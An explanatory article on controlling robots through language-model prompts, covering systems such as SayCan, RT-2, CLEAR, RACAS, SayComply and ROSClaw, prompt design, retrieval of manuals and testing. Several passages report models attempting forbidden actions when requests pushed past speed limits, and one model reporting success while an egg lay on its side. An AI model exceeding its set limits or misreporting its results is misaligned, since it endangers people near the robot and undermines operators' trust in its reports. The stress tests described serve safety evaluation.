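# Directing Robots with Prompts in Rapidly Changing Deployments

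## What it means to direct a robot with a prompt

Directing a robot with a prompt means controlling it through written instructions to a language model. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text, and often images, to produce text, code or commands in reply to an input, called the prompt. The prompt typically describes the robot, the actions it can perform and the task set by the operator, the person who supervises the robot. The model replies with an action, ordinary robot software carries it out, and the cycle repeats with new sensor data. The operator can change the robot's behaviour by editing the prompt.

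Researchers began to build such systems in 2022. The approach appeals most to people who send robots into places that nobody can prepare in advance, such as disaster sites, industrial plants and open country.

Older methods gave the operator less freedom than prompts do. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) lists the usual ones as direct remote control, predefined paths and reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Some robots accepted words, but only those a programmer had already linked to particular behaviours. Such a robot might respond to "pick up the red ball" but not to "get me the red ball".

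### Prompting and fine-tuning

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Fine-tuning is further training that changes these parameters, while prompting changes only the model's input.

Prompting works as well as it does because of in-context learning. Given a few worked examples in its prompt, a model can apply the pattern to a new case, in a fixed format or in code, without further training. *A Survey on Integration of Large Language Models with Intelligent Robots* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) discusses this alongside kinds of fine-tuning that need less computation, such as adapters, which are small trainable networks inserted into each layer of a model. Adapters still need training data and someone who can run the training. However, a minor change in a prompt's wording can change the reply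 unpredictably, so prompt engineering, the work of choosing and testing a prompt's wording, examples and format, involves a good deal of trial and error.

### The layers of a robot's software

Most working robots come with a programming interface, a set of functions that let outside software read the sensors and drive the motors. Getting the robot to do a useful job takes several more layers of software, which *RACAS* (Ashley, Przepióra and colleagues, 2026) describes as perception, planning and control. If an operator wants a four-legged robot to photograph a pressure gauge, perception software finds the gauge in the camera image. Planning software works out that the robot must walk to the gauge before it takes the picture. Control software turns "walk to the gauge" into commands for that robot's motors. The lowest layer is the low-level controller, conventional software that moves the joints,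 keeps the robot upright and steers it around obstacles.

A language model usually takes over the planning, and a model that accepts images can also do some of the perception. It seldom replaces the low-level controller, because it is too slow. RACAS, a system built by Ashley and colleagues, produced one action every five to ten seconds and spent most of that time waiting for a remote model to reply. A legged robot would fall over if it had to wait that long for an instruction at every step. Designers therefore often give the model a command library, a fixed list of functions such as "go to a place" or "inspect an object", and leave the movement to the controller.

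### SayCan, Code as Policies and RT-2

In 2022, language models lacked information about the robot they were planning for. Asked for help with a spilled drink, a model might recommend a vacuum cleaner even if the room didn't have one and the robot couldn't use one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem with SayCan, a system that used Google's language model PaLM to direct a one-armed wheeled robot in an office kitchen.

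SayCan used the language model to score a list of robot skills rather than to write a plan freely. Each skill had a short label, such as "pick up the sponge", and the model gave every label a probability of being the right next step. A second score estimated the chance that the robot could complete the skill from its current position. For grasping, that score came from a value function, a network trained with reinforcement learning to predict success from the camera image. SayCan multiplied the two scores, ran the skill with the highest product, and added its label to the prompt. It repeated these steps until the label with the highest product was "done".

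In an example with invented numbers, an operator wants an apple but none is in view. The language model gives "pick up the apple" a score of 0.6 and "find an apple" 0.3. The second score is 0.1 for picking up and 0.9 for finding. Multiplying the two scores for each action gives 0.06 for picking up and 0.27 for finding, so the robot looks for an apple.

Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, and human raters judged the results by majority vote. SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions and successfully carried out 74% of the full set. When the researchers removed the second score, correct plans fell to 67%. The language model caused most of the full system's errors, often by ending the plan early, for instance after the robot had fetched one of two objects.

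A robot with a fixed list of skills can follow "Move the can a bit to the right" only if somebody has already built a skill for that. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had the language model write a short program instead. The prompt named the functions that the program could call to find objects and move the robot, and showed a few instructions with the matching code. Given "move rightwards until you see the apple", the model wrote a loop that kept the robot moving sideways and checked the object detector on each pass. If a program called a function that did not exist, the system prompted the model to write that function as well.

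In a simulation with coloured blocks and bowls, Liang and colleagues compared this method, with one worked example per task, against CLIPort, a control model trained on 30,000 demonstrations. With familiar instructions and objects, the two performed fairly similarly. The code-writing model scored 97% on tasks with many steps, against 79% for CLIPort, while CLIPort scored 97% on tasks that required exact geometry, against 89% for the code-writing model. With unfamiliar instructions and objects, CLIPort scored roughly zero on both kinds of task, while the code-writing model scored 80% on tasks with many steps and 62% on those requiring exact geometry. Blocks on a simulated table are an easy setting, though, and Liang and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell in advance whether a given program would be correct.

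Both systems left physical movement to separate software that gained nothing from the language model's general knowledge. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) removed that division in *RT-2*. They fine-tuned models that already handled images and text, using recordings of robots at work mixed with web data to preserve the models' general knowledge. RT-2 received a camera image and an instruction and output eight whole numbers. One indicated whether the task was finished, three set the gripper's change in position, three set its change in rotation and the last set how far it opened. The robot made that small movement, took another picture and repeated the process.

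Brohan and colleagues called this a vision-language-action model, and the name stuck. In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did roughly twice as well as the next-best systems with objects, backgrounds and rooms that were absent from its robot training. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes a famous demonstration in which the robot was told to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift and moved it to her photograph on the counter, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. But RT-2 learned no new movements from the web, so a prompt could only direct a familiar grasp towards an unfamiliar target. The largest version ran in a data centre and managed only one to three commands a second.

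In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. Williams (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that it could specify exact gripper positions itself. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), Astra outranked 40 public robot-control models on a benchmark. A prompt could now direct single movements without any robot training, although Astra paused for seconds at a time between movements and unsafe actions halted the benchmark study's trials on real robots.

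### What a new task costs

Somebody with a robot and a new task can therefore write code, collect demonstrations and train a model, or change a prompt.

Writing code for a robot requires no training data, but it does require programmers, usually with different specialties. Ashley and colleagues point out that engineers who understand a robot's motors, sensors and communication links rarely specialise in planning and learning, and that specialists in planning and learning rarely understand those components. Gao and Wang (2026) describe how drone developers connect perception, planning, flight control, logging and safety modules by hand, often for one particular task. They spend their time on design and testing, and have to repeat much of that work when the task changes. In return, the robot behaves predictably. Ashley and colleagues' own system runs on prompts, but they still expect finished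 products to need custom engineering, if only because a language model's output varies randomly.

Demonstrations also take a lot of work, but of a different kind. RT-2's robot data came from 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen, and Lee puts the number of recorded tasks above 130,000, each with a person steering the robot by remote control. The project also needed machine-learning engineers and a lot of computing. These figures cover a whole repertoire of tasks in the early 2020s, so they are a poor guide to the work of adding one task to a model that exists today. A different robot, however, can require new recordings and another round of training.

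Directing a robot with a prompt takes little visible work or money. Ashley and colleagues moved RACAS from one robot to another by writing three text files: a description of the robot, a list of its permitted actions and a statement of the task. They spent less than $100 on language models across all the experiments. Whoever writes the files must know the robot well but doesn't need to know how to train a model, and an edit takes effect the next time the model runs.

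That comparison understates the work behind prompting, because someone has usually had to build the layers underneath first. SayCan's planner needed only a prompt, but its grasping skills drew on 68,000 demonstrations that human operators recorded with ten robots over 11 months. *Code as Policies* relied on ready-made object detectors and movement functions. If a robot of this kind has no command for turning a valve, rewording the prompt will not supply one. Models such as Astra are less limited because they can assemble a movement from gripper positions, but they do so slowly and, so far, not very dependably. Prompting takes little work when a robot already has good commands and the new task only requires combining them differently.

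### What changes in a rapidly changing deployment

A rapidly changing deployment is one in which the place, the task, the robot, the rules or the model can change faster than engineers can rewrite the code or record new demonstrations. The ease of rearranging a robot's behavior with a prompt matters most in these deployments.

When Ahn and colleagues moved SayCan from the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills to a real one, the rate of correct plans fell from 84% to 81%, and the rate of successful execution fell from 74% to 60%. The move reduced the arm's performance much more than the language model's. The change was mild, since the mock kitchen mirrored the real one and the robot knew the locations of objects beforehand. Robots in open country often have no complete map. Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues (2025) note in *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground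 Robots* that these robots must explore as they go, get past obstacles and handle unexpected sensor readings.

In the same kitchen, Ahn and colleagues extended SayCan to a new task, handling drawers, by listing the new skills as options, attaching their success scores and adding an example to the prompt. The system planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but completed only a third of them. The rest failed because the arm could not reliably string the movements together. This is a problem for an operator in a hurry, because a sensible plan is poor evidence that the robot can carry it out.

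RACAS is the clearest example of changing the robot. Given new text files, the same program controlled a wheeled vehicle, an underwater vehicle and an experimental robotic limb so new that it was very unlikely to appear in the language model's training data. Each robot had to find an object that was out of sight at the start, and the two vehicles also had to approach it. The limb needed about 10 actions on average, compared with 22 for random movement and a theoretical minimum of three. Ashley and colleagues report that the system completed every task they set. None of the tasks involved grasping or handling anything, and the robots misjudged their risk of collision because the cameras did not measure depth directly.

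A rule might change when, for example, a supervisor at a chemical plant closes one corridor to robots until a repair crew has left. The operator adds a sentence to the robot's standing instructions without changing the map or the code. The robot's next plan should avoid the corridor, but the added sentence does not guarantee that the model will comply.

The model itself can change, whether because a supplier withdraws it or because a better one appears. When Ahn and colleagues replaced PaLM with another Google model, FLAN, and kept the robot and its skills the same, correct plans fell from 84% to 70%. *Language, Camera, Autonomy! Prompt-engineered Robot Control for Rapidly Evolving Deployment* (Macdonald, Mallick and colleagues, 2024) describes CLEAR, a platform built to run robots from prompts alone. On CLEAR, three language models differed in which actions they favoured and how readily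 they took human instruction. Newer models are not interchangeable either. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash did far worse than Astra through the same interface. An operator who swaps the model therefore has to test the robot again, even if the prompt stays the same.

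## How a prompt sets a robot's behaviour

CLEAR, the prompt-only platform from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, uses plain language for the steps between a camera image and a robot's movement, which makes those steps easy to follow. Macdonald and colleagues built it in 2024 from ready-made models. They provided one version for a quadcopter simulated in the Unity game engine and another for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot.

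### From camera image to command

Each cycle of CLEAR begins with a camera image. Computer-vision software detects what is in the image and produces a written description. CLEAR combines the description with the operator's instruction, if there is one, and sends the result to a language model as a prompt. CLEAR then converts the model's text output into an action the robot can perform.

Suppose Spot stands in a corridor with an open door ahead and a chair to its left, and the operator has typed "find the way out". The detector's output becomes a sentence about the door and the chair. The model outputs an instruction to walk forward, and the software issues the walking command. To keep the robot well away from furniture, the operator would add one more sentence to the prompt.

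In this arrangement, the language model gets information about the scene only from the description. If the detector has no label for floodwater, the prompt will contain no mention of it, and careful wording elsewhere cannot make up for the omission.

Later systems loosened this restriction. In RACAS, the system that ran three very different robots from text files, one language model writes a question about the camera image, such as whether a fire extinguisher is visible. A second model examines the image and answers in words, and the first model then picks an action. A third model keeps a record of the scene, the robot's position, the important past commands and the state of the task. It rewrites this record after every action instead of adding to it, so the prompt stays short. For example, if the robot moves left, an object recorded as "in front" becomes "front-right".

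Ashley and colleagues found that their robots spent most of their time looking for the target. In a real laboratory, the wheeled robot averaged about 26 actions, while one that already knew the target's position could have done the task in seven. Once the target came into view, the robot drove almost straight to it.

Other designs give the model images instead of a written description. *Butter-Bench* (2025) tested language models this way on a small wheeled robot. The software captured camera images and an annotated map at the start and end of each movement, plus another image for every second of driving. The model chose one high-level action at a time.

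Whether models receive a scene as words or pictures also affects how they compare. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) connected four language models to the same robots through ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source robot software. On tasks that depended on the camera, the best and worst models were 34 percentage points apart when the models that had vision used their own. The gap shrank to 18 points when one vision model wrote the scene description for all four. Roughly half of the difference therefore came from perception rather than planning.

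Macdonald and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2 on CLEAR. GPT-4 did best, executing tasks successfully 97% of the time, but this rate depends on the tasks as much as on the model. On ROSClaw, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 97.5% of direct commands such as "Move forward 1 m", but only 74% of jobs with several steps, such as a patrol between three points. CLEAR's 97% is therefore a poor predictor of success on a long mission in an unfamiliar place. The three models tested on CLEAR also differed in how well they applied new knowledge, which matters most to an operator who has to add a fact halfway through a job.

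### The parts of a robot prompt

Much of the usual advice on writing robot prompts dates from the months after ChatGPT's release. *ChatGPT for Robotics* (Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Microsoft, describes a procedure in which engineers first write a library of commands. The user then writes a prompt describing the goal and the functions ChatGPT may use, and ChatGPT replies with a program. The user reads the program or runs it in a simulator, asks for corrections in ordinary conversation, and sends it to the robot only when satisfied.

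They recommended that a prompt cover the available functions, the surroundings, the robot's current state, the constraints, the goal and some solved examples, and specify the form of the reply. A complete prompt in OpenXRIF's *Prompting Experiments* contains most of these parts. The OpenXRIF project converts plain-language requests into instructions for a robot that moves between named places in a building.

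The prompt opens by giving the model a role, which is to control a robot that navigates through a building and to turn requests into valid instructions. A role can also narrow the model's task. *ForeSay* (2026) includes a prompt that casts the model as an annotator who describes objects for a separate program, which selects the robot arm's movements. The prompt forbids verbs such as "lift" and "push", along with any description of future states, to keep the model from planning the movements itself.

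The commands come next in the prompt. Vemprala and colleagues stressed giving functions descriptive names, because the model infers from a name what a function does and how it fits with the others. ChatGPT made up inputs when the list of functions was vague, and answered in open-ended prose that a robot could not run when there was no list.

An example in which ChatGPT programs a household robot to make an omelette shows how easily a prompt can be vague. The prompt listed an object's name as the input to one movement function but described the destination as a set of coordinates. ChatGPT's program passed coordinates in most of its calls but the words "oil" and "bowl" in two of them. The program also picked up eggs, although the list of available objects contained none. A person would overlook both slips, but either could stop the program on a real robot.

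A prompt usually describes the surroundings with a semantic map, which lists named places and objects and the routes between them. For a robot arm, it can use a coordinate system instead. One prompt in *ForeSay*, for a model that chooses an arm's next position, gives the unit as metres, defines which way each axis points and puts the floor at height zero. Without the axis directions, a number intended to move the arm left might move it right. The description also includes where the robot is, what it is holding and what it has already done.

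Limits are the part of the prompt that most resembles a safety rule. Cardenas and colleagues tested whether stating them has any effect, using GPT-5.2 on a small wheeled robot. They ran ten requests that pushed the robot to break its limits, such as "Maximum speed, no limits", ten times each. Separate software blocked every command over the limit, so the test measured only how often the model tried to exceed it. The model made at least one forbidden attempt in 12% of runs when the prompt omitted the numerical speed limits, compared with 9% when the prompt included them. In ROSA, a comparable system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the rate was 22% without the limits and 14% with them.

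The test is only weak evidence that visible limits make a model behave more safely, though Cardenas and colleagues take it as confirmation. With a hundred runs in each condition, the difference between 12 and 9 could easily be chance, and the difference between 22 and 14 is suggestive at best. The test does show that a model can try to exceed a limit that is in its prompt.

Examples show the model a request and a good reply, but they can contradict the rest of the prompt. The rules in OpenXRIF's prompt require an error message whenever a request goes beyond navigating, speaking and waiting. Yet its first example is a request to pick something up and drop it off elsewhere, and the sample reply only sends the robot to the two places. Another example returns a different error message from the one in the rules. The model can't follow both the rules and these examples, and it is hard to know in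 advance which it will follow. Vemprala and colleagues had warned about a related problem, that examples bias the model towards their own pattern, and advised users to vary them.

Last, the reply format lets ordinary software read the answer. OpenXRIF used JSON, a plain-text format of labelled fields, with one field for the action and another for its input. Vemprala and colleagues had ChatGPT wrap its code in labelled tags so that a program could find it among the surrounding explanation. Formatting still causes failures in newer systems. On ROSClaw, 38% of the failures by Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, involved badly formed inputs such as a speed that was not a number, compared with 8% of the failures by Claude.

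These parts can fit in a short prompt. ROSClaw's standing instructions contain four behavioural rules: check the sensors, obey the limits, explain the reasoning and make a new plan if the software blocks a command. Software generates the list of commands by querying the robot, so nobody has to type it. The design of that list determines what the model can do.

### What each technique contributes

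In *A Comparison of Prompt Engineering Techniques for Task Planning and Execution*, Bode, Pätzold and colleagues (2024) measured how several additions to a prompt affected a simulated robot's performance. The robot worked in a four-room home and could carry two objects at once. Its five functions were driving to a room, finding objects, grasping, placing and exiting.

The robot had four tasks. In Fetch, it had to bring the user an object from another room. In Conditional, it had to look for one object and bring back a second or a third depending on whether the first was there. In Equals, it had to count, for example by moving one fork to the parlour for every orange in the kitchen. In Distribute, it had to leave at least one copy of an object in every room. A run failed if the model produced an invalid function call or had not met the goal by the end, and the simulation stopped after 40 calls.

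The simplest prompt gave only the task and the functions. Bode and colleagues then tried five additions, alone or together. The first hid any function that could not work at that moment, such as "place" when the robot held nothing. The second was a human-written example of a successful Equals task. The third, chain-of-thought prompting, required the model to write a step-by-step plan before it acted, and a new one every 15 calls. The fourth, ReAct, had the model reason in writing between actions. The fifth added a summary of the robot's state and known objects to the end of the prompt.

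The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the combinations, with GPT-3.5 Turbo before the slash (50 runs per task) and GPT-4 Turbo after it (20 runs per task).

| Prompt | Fetch | Conditional | Equals | Distribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and functions only | 2 / 100 | 0 / 90 | 0 / 85 | 0 / 45 |
| Unusable functions hidden | 22 / 100 | 0 / 65 | 0 / 60 | 4 / 90 |
| Same, with worked example | 100 / 100 | 38 / 100 | 20 / 70 | 2 / 65 |
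| Same, with example and ReAct | 100 / 100 | 44 / 100 | 10 / 95 | 10 / 70 |
| Same, with example, ReAct and state summary | 100 / 100 | 72 / 100 | 14 / 100 | 0 / 50 |

The worked example made the biggest difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model. It raised the model's score on Fetch from 22% to 100%, even though the example showed a different task. But using the better model mattered more than any prompting technique. On the three harder tasks, GPT-4 Turbo with the plainest prompt did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did with any prompt Bode and colleagues tried.

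No prompt was best on every task. Hiding unusable functions doubled GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on Distribute but lowered it by 25 points on both Conditional and Equals. The most elaborate prompt completed every Equals run but only half of the Distribute runs, so an engineer who had tuned the prompt on Equals alone would have chosen badly for Distribute. Some of these differences are noise, since one run out of twenty changes a score by five points, but the drop on Distribute from 90% to 50% is eight runs, which is harder to attribute to chance.

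Elaborate prompts also made replies slower. A language model generates its reply piece by piece, so each plan it writes adds waiting time. On Equals, GPT-4 Turbo took 24 seconds with the simplest prompt and 72 seconds with the most elaborate one.

These results describe models from early 2024, and some of the techniques have since moved from the prompt into the system around it. *Butter-Bench* ran its robot in a loop modelled on ReAct, and RACAS writes out its reasoning before each action. Newer models may also depend less on exact phrasing. Cardenas and colleagues wrote two paraphrases of their standing instructions and reran eight direct commands with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Completion rates across the three wordings differed by less than three points. This result is reassuring for commands that nearly always succeed, but it is much weaker evidence about long jobs or ambiguous requests.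 A faithful paraphrase also changes the prompt less than a new rule or fact would.

### Bringing operating manuals into the prompt

General-purpose models have not learned an industrial site's inspection procedures, floor plans and safety documents, or the manual for its robot. Together, these documents can be too long for one prompt. Even when they fit, irrelevant pages make the model more likely to rely on the wrong one.

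*SayComply* (Ginting, Kim and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by retrieving only the pages relevant to each request, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Before the robot is deployed, software converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a request comes in, the software converts it in the same way and compares its embedding with the stored ones. It does this using cosine similarity, which for two embeddings **a** and **b** is **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|). The result is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

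This kind of plain search often misses the right manual, because a long document covers many subjects and its embedding matches none of them closely. SayComply therefore sorts its sources into levels. The bottom level holds records, such as past inspection data and the robot's history. Above it are short site instructions like those an experienced worker gives a newcomer. The top level holds the full manuals, and at least one site instruction refers to each of them.

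The software first finds the two site instructions closest to the request, then looks for the best manual among those they mention. If an operator asks for a check of the fire extinguishers, for example, the search might find a site instruction on monthly extinguisher checks, which points to the inspection manual, and it would not have to compare the request with the air conditioning manual. A table of readings has little meaning for an embedding to capture, so for records the software gives a language model the titles and short descriptions and has it pick the useful ones.

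The retrieved text then goes into the planner's prompt with the request and the list of robot tasks. Ginting and colleagues define the aim as maximising the probability that a plan completes the request plus β times the probability that it complies with the documents, where β is a weight much larger than 1. A plan that skips a safety rule to finish the job should therefore score lower than one that obeys the rule and leaves the job undone. To pursue this aim, the prompt instructs the planner to check the request against the retrieved text, justify its plan, and refuse a request that breaks the rules. The robot carries out only the first step of the plan, reports back and gets an updated plan.

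In simulation, Ginting and colleagues tested SayComply with GPT-4 on 70 requests and 62 manuals, instructions and files. The requests covered plant inspection, office maintenance and the safe operation of the robot, and some were written to break the rules. SayComply's plans complied with the documents for 91.4% of the requests. With a standard search that took the three closest documents, the figure was 72.9%, and for a planner that had only the floor plans and a map of objects, it was 32.9%.

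The last comparison is unfair because that planner never received the rules it was supposed to follow. The comparison with the standard search is more informative. SayComply did better mostly because it found the right text more often, retrieving enough information for 92.9% of the requests, against 65.7% for the standard search. When SayComply had the right pages but still produced a bad plan, it was usually because the model had misread a table of past observations.

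Ginting and colleagues also put the system on a Spot robot in the office of Field AI, the robotics company where most of them worked. While the robot first walked around the office on its own, they explained the site to it aloud, and the software stored each remark with the room where the robot received it. Spot then handled 15 office and maintenance requests. The researchers give no success rate for these runs, so the runs show that the method works on a real robot but not how reliably. They also wrote the 70 simulated requests themselves, for their own building.

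Today's models accept far longer prompts. Cardenas and colleagues list limits between 400,000 and a million tokens (pieces of words) for the four models they used, enough for many manuals. Retrieval still makes sense when a small model has to run on the robot without an internet connection, or when a long prompt would fit but distract the model.

### A flooded substation

An invented example puts the parts together. A four-legged robot is inspecting a flooded electrical substation. It has two readings to photograph, a battery meter in the control building and an oil gauge on the transformer, and it has just finished the first. The model receives this prompt:

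```
Role: You plan for a four-legged inspection robot at an
  electrical substation. An operator supervises it remotely.
Commands: go_to(place), photograph(object), report(text)
Places: gate, control building, transformer, north path,
  east walkway (runs beside the east fence)
Routes: control building to transformer by the east walkway, 40 m
        control building to transformer by the north path, 90 m
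Conditions: The yard is under about 10 cm of water.
Limits: Do not enter water deeper than 20 cm.
  Photograph any damaged equipment and report it.
Example: For the request "Check the gate", reply
  {"action": "go_to", "input": "gate",
   "reason": "The gate must be in view first."}
Reply format: One command at a time, in JSON, as in the example.
Task: Photograph the battery meter in the control building
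  and the oil gauge on the transformer.
Current state: Robot in the control building.
  Battery meter photographed.
```

A sensible reply is to go to the east walkway, which is on the shorter route to the transformer. Before the robot sets off, a fire officer at the fence calls the operator, who types one sentence. The software leaves the rest of the prompt alone and adds the sentence at the end, so that the prompt now finishes like this:

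```
Task: Photograph the battery meter in the control building
  and the oil gauge on the transformer.
Current state: Robot in the control building.
  Battery meter photographed.
Update from operator, 14:20: Cables are down by the east fence.
```

The operator means it as a warning, and a model that reads it that way should choose the north path despite the extra 50 metres. The model uses its general knowledge to connect fallen cables and standing water with electric shock.

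But the sentence contains no instruction, and the prompt has a standing rule about damaged equipment, which includes fallen cables. A model could reasonably treat the cables as a new inspection target and send the robot down the east walkway to photograph them at close range. The rule became hazardous only when the new sentence was added.

A better update would be: "Cables are down by the east fence and may be live. Do not use the east walkway. Do not approach the cables to photograph them." The field for the model's reason also helps, because if it mentions photographing the cables, an operator who reads it before the robot moves can catch the misreading. A stronger safeguard is to put the rule in a plan checker, separate software that can reject any route along the east walkway regardless of how the model interprets the update.

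Retrieving manuals might not help here. The substation's safety manual probably has a page on fallen lines, but SayComply selects pages when a request arrives and reuses them each time it replans. If news of a fallen line came in halfway through the task, SayComply would retrieve the right page only if the operator submitted the news as a new request.

### Why small changes need new tests

Different models could well respond differently to the substation update. Cardenas and colleagues gave four models the same prompt, the same wheeled robot and the command "Shake and bake", American slang for hurrying up. Claude Opus 4.6 had the robot swivel from side to side and then drive forward. GPT-5.2 rocked it back and forth four times without turning, Gemini 3.1 Pro drove it in a spiral, and Llama 4 Maverick moved it forward for one second.

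The same set of ten open-ended commands included "Something is behind you" and "Something seems wrong", which, like the report of fallen cables, state a fact and leave the model to decide how to respond. Two people who did not know which model was controlling the robot rated its behaviour on all ten. They judged it coherent and appropriate in 72% of Claude's runs, 65% of GPT-5.2's, 58% of Gemini's and 38% of Llama's.

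On the 20 tasks with a definite goal, the models ranked in the same order, from 86.5% for Claude down to 66.8% for Llama. The order changed when requests pushed the robot to break its limits. GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden action in 9% of those runs, Claude in 14%, Gemini in 31% and Llama in 43%. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude could be due to chance, but the overall spread could not. A model that completes more tasks doesn't necessarily stay within its limits more often, so an operator who replaces a model needs to test both.

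The models also failed in different ways. Llama often sent the same command again after the software blocked it, and these loops made up 31% of its failures and 4% of Claude's. Safeguards designed around one model's typical failures may therefore miss those of its replacement. All four models date from early 2026, and Cardenas and colleagues warn against treating the scores as lasting rankings. The practical difficulty will remain after the scores are out of date, because switching models on ROSClaw takes under two minutes and finding out how the switch has changed the robot's behaviour takes far longer.

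Wording causes a similar problem, because a change that fixes one failure can cause another. OpenXRIF describes this happening during the development of its prompt. The first version had trouble with place names, so the developers added instructions for approximate matching. The model still sometimes failed to connect "E7 ideas clinic" with the place listed as "ideas clinic". They then told the model to trust its own judgement, which made the results worse. Requiring an exact match made the model more consistent, but it also ruled out "ideas room", a good description of the same place. Finally, they gave each place a list of keywords and accepted a request if it contained one of them and pointed clearly to a single place.

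Each of these versions would have looked like an improvement to someone who tested only the complaint it was meant to fix, so anyone who changes a prompt needs to rerun the requests that used to work as well as the one that failed. The evidence for the final version is limited, because the developers checked it with only one model, Cohere's Command R+, on a sample of ten requests.

It is better still to hold back some test cases while writing a prompt. Otherwise the prompt can end up fitted to the cases it is tested on, and its score will overstate how well it works. *ForeSay* describes prompts that the researchers wrote and adjusted on 15 development layouts (arrangements of the scene set aside for this purpose) before running them on the layouts used for evaluation.

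One successful run of each case is not enough either, because a model's output varies between runs with the same prompt. A prompt that made the robot fail 26% of the time would still produce ten successful runs in a row about once in twenty attempts, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. At the substation, ten successful runs in a simulator would rule out a prompt that usually sends the robot towards the cables, but not one that does so about one time in ten.

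## What the model is allowed to command

The commands a designer lets a language model use determine which decisions the model makes and which stay with conventional software. The model can pick from a command library, write a program that calls the library, or directly set positions for the robot's hand or gripper. Each successive option gives the model more freedom and leaves less software that could stop a bad decision from causing a bad movement.

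### Picking from a command library

A model with a command library receives the task, the robot's current state and the list of functions. It returns one function with its inputs, such as "go to" and "transformer". Conventional software then plans the route, and the low-level controller handles balance and obstacles. Since the model cannot command a movement that isn't in the library, its mistakes are fairly predictable. It can choose the wrong function or the wrong target, put the steps in the wrong order, or end the job early.

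Some commands come with more protection than others. ROSClaw, for example, gives the model two ways to drive a wheeled robot. The model can send a destination to Nav2, a ROS 2 navigation package that plans a route and avoids obstacles, or it can send a speed and a turning rate to the wheels. Cardenas and colleagues had their software block any speed above one metre per second, but the robot can still hit a wall at a lower speed. They also provide an optional check that uses the robot's laser scanner to stop it from moving forward within 35 centimetres of an obstacle. An engineer who doesn't want to depend on that check can leave the speed command out of the library.

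### Writing code that calls the library

The model can instead receive a similar list of functions and return a whole program, as in *Code as Policies*. A loop in the program can do work that would otherwise need a reply from the model at every step. The low-level controller still handles each movement the program calls.

Letting a model write programs to control a robot adds the usual programming errors. A program can loop forever, confuse metres with centimetres, or run into a situation its author did not foresee. A model that issues one command at a time gets the result of each before it chooses the next, whereas a program responds only to the results it was written to check.

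Writing code does not have to lower the success rate if the functions are good. *ALRM* (2026) compared writing code with calling functions one at a time on a simulated robot arm. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the closed models, averaged 92.6% with code and 93.5% with individual function calls.

Lower-level functions make the model's job much harder. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a test of models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on seven tasks, from lifting a cube to coordinating two arms. With a ready-made function such as "grasp object X and lift it", the models only had to arrange the steps. Success rates fell sharply when they had to build the grasp themselves from image processing, depth measurements, grasp planning and inverse kinematics (calculating the joint angles that put a robot's hand in a given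 place). Even the strongest models then failed most of the tasks.

Code can also replace the low-level controller, and then nothing else keeps the robot from falling. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had models write balancing programs for simulated legged robots. The best programs kept a four-legged robot upright for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. None of the models got a humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position.

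### Setting positions directly

Under direct control, the model receives camera images and returns numbers. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) tested this with a simulated two-armed robot. Astra received the instruction, camera images, the arms' positions and a history of earlier actions, and it returned a target position for each hand and a command for each gripper. The robot took one to five small steps towards the targets before Astra received new images.

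Conventional software still works out the joint angles and moves the motors, and the interface checks that the numbers are within the permitted range. But this software has no information about the task. If the model estimates a cup's position two centimetres too far to the left, the arm will go accurately to the wrong place and may knock the cup over. The model also has to judge when the job is finished. In one of the Galbot Team's tests, Astra had to stand an egg upright and reported success while the egg lay on its side.

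Direct control worked very well on simple tasks and poorly on complicated ones. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts at ten one-armed tasks, most of which involved picking something up and putting it somewhere else. It succeeded in 13 of 50 attempts at ten two-armed tasks, including folding clothes and building a tower. With simulated human-like hands, Astra averaged 17 points out of 100 for task completion. It could fail at the first grasp, for example when all the fingers closed at once and pushed the object away.

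The Galbot Team also tried a combination in which a vision-language-action model called π0.5 proposed movements and Astra accepted or replaced them. This raised the success rate on the two-armed tasks from 26% to 48%, although Astra supplied only about one step in seven. On the one-armed tasks, the combination succeeded 92% of the time, slightly less than Astra alone at 98%. π0.5 had been trained on the two-armed tasks but not on the one-armed ones, where its success rate by itself was only 36%. The two sets also differed in difficulty, so training may not fully explain the reversal. Still, an operator with a new task should not expect much help from a model that hasn't been trained for it.

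A language model that supervises another model can also make the mistake of overruling it when it is right. Berman and colleagues tested language models older than Astra as supervisors of the vision-language-action model. On 40 familiar kitchen tasks, every one of them did worse than the vision-language-action model did without supervision. Claude Mythos Preview did worse than some weaker models because it intervened too often. But on three unfamiliar tasks that the vision-language-action model could never complete alone, Mythos Preview's corrections led to a fair number of successes.

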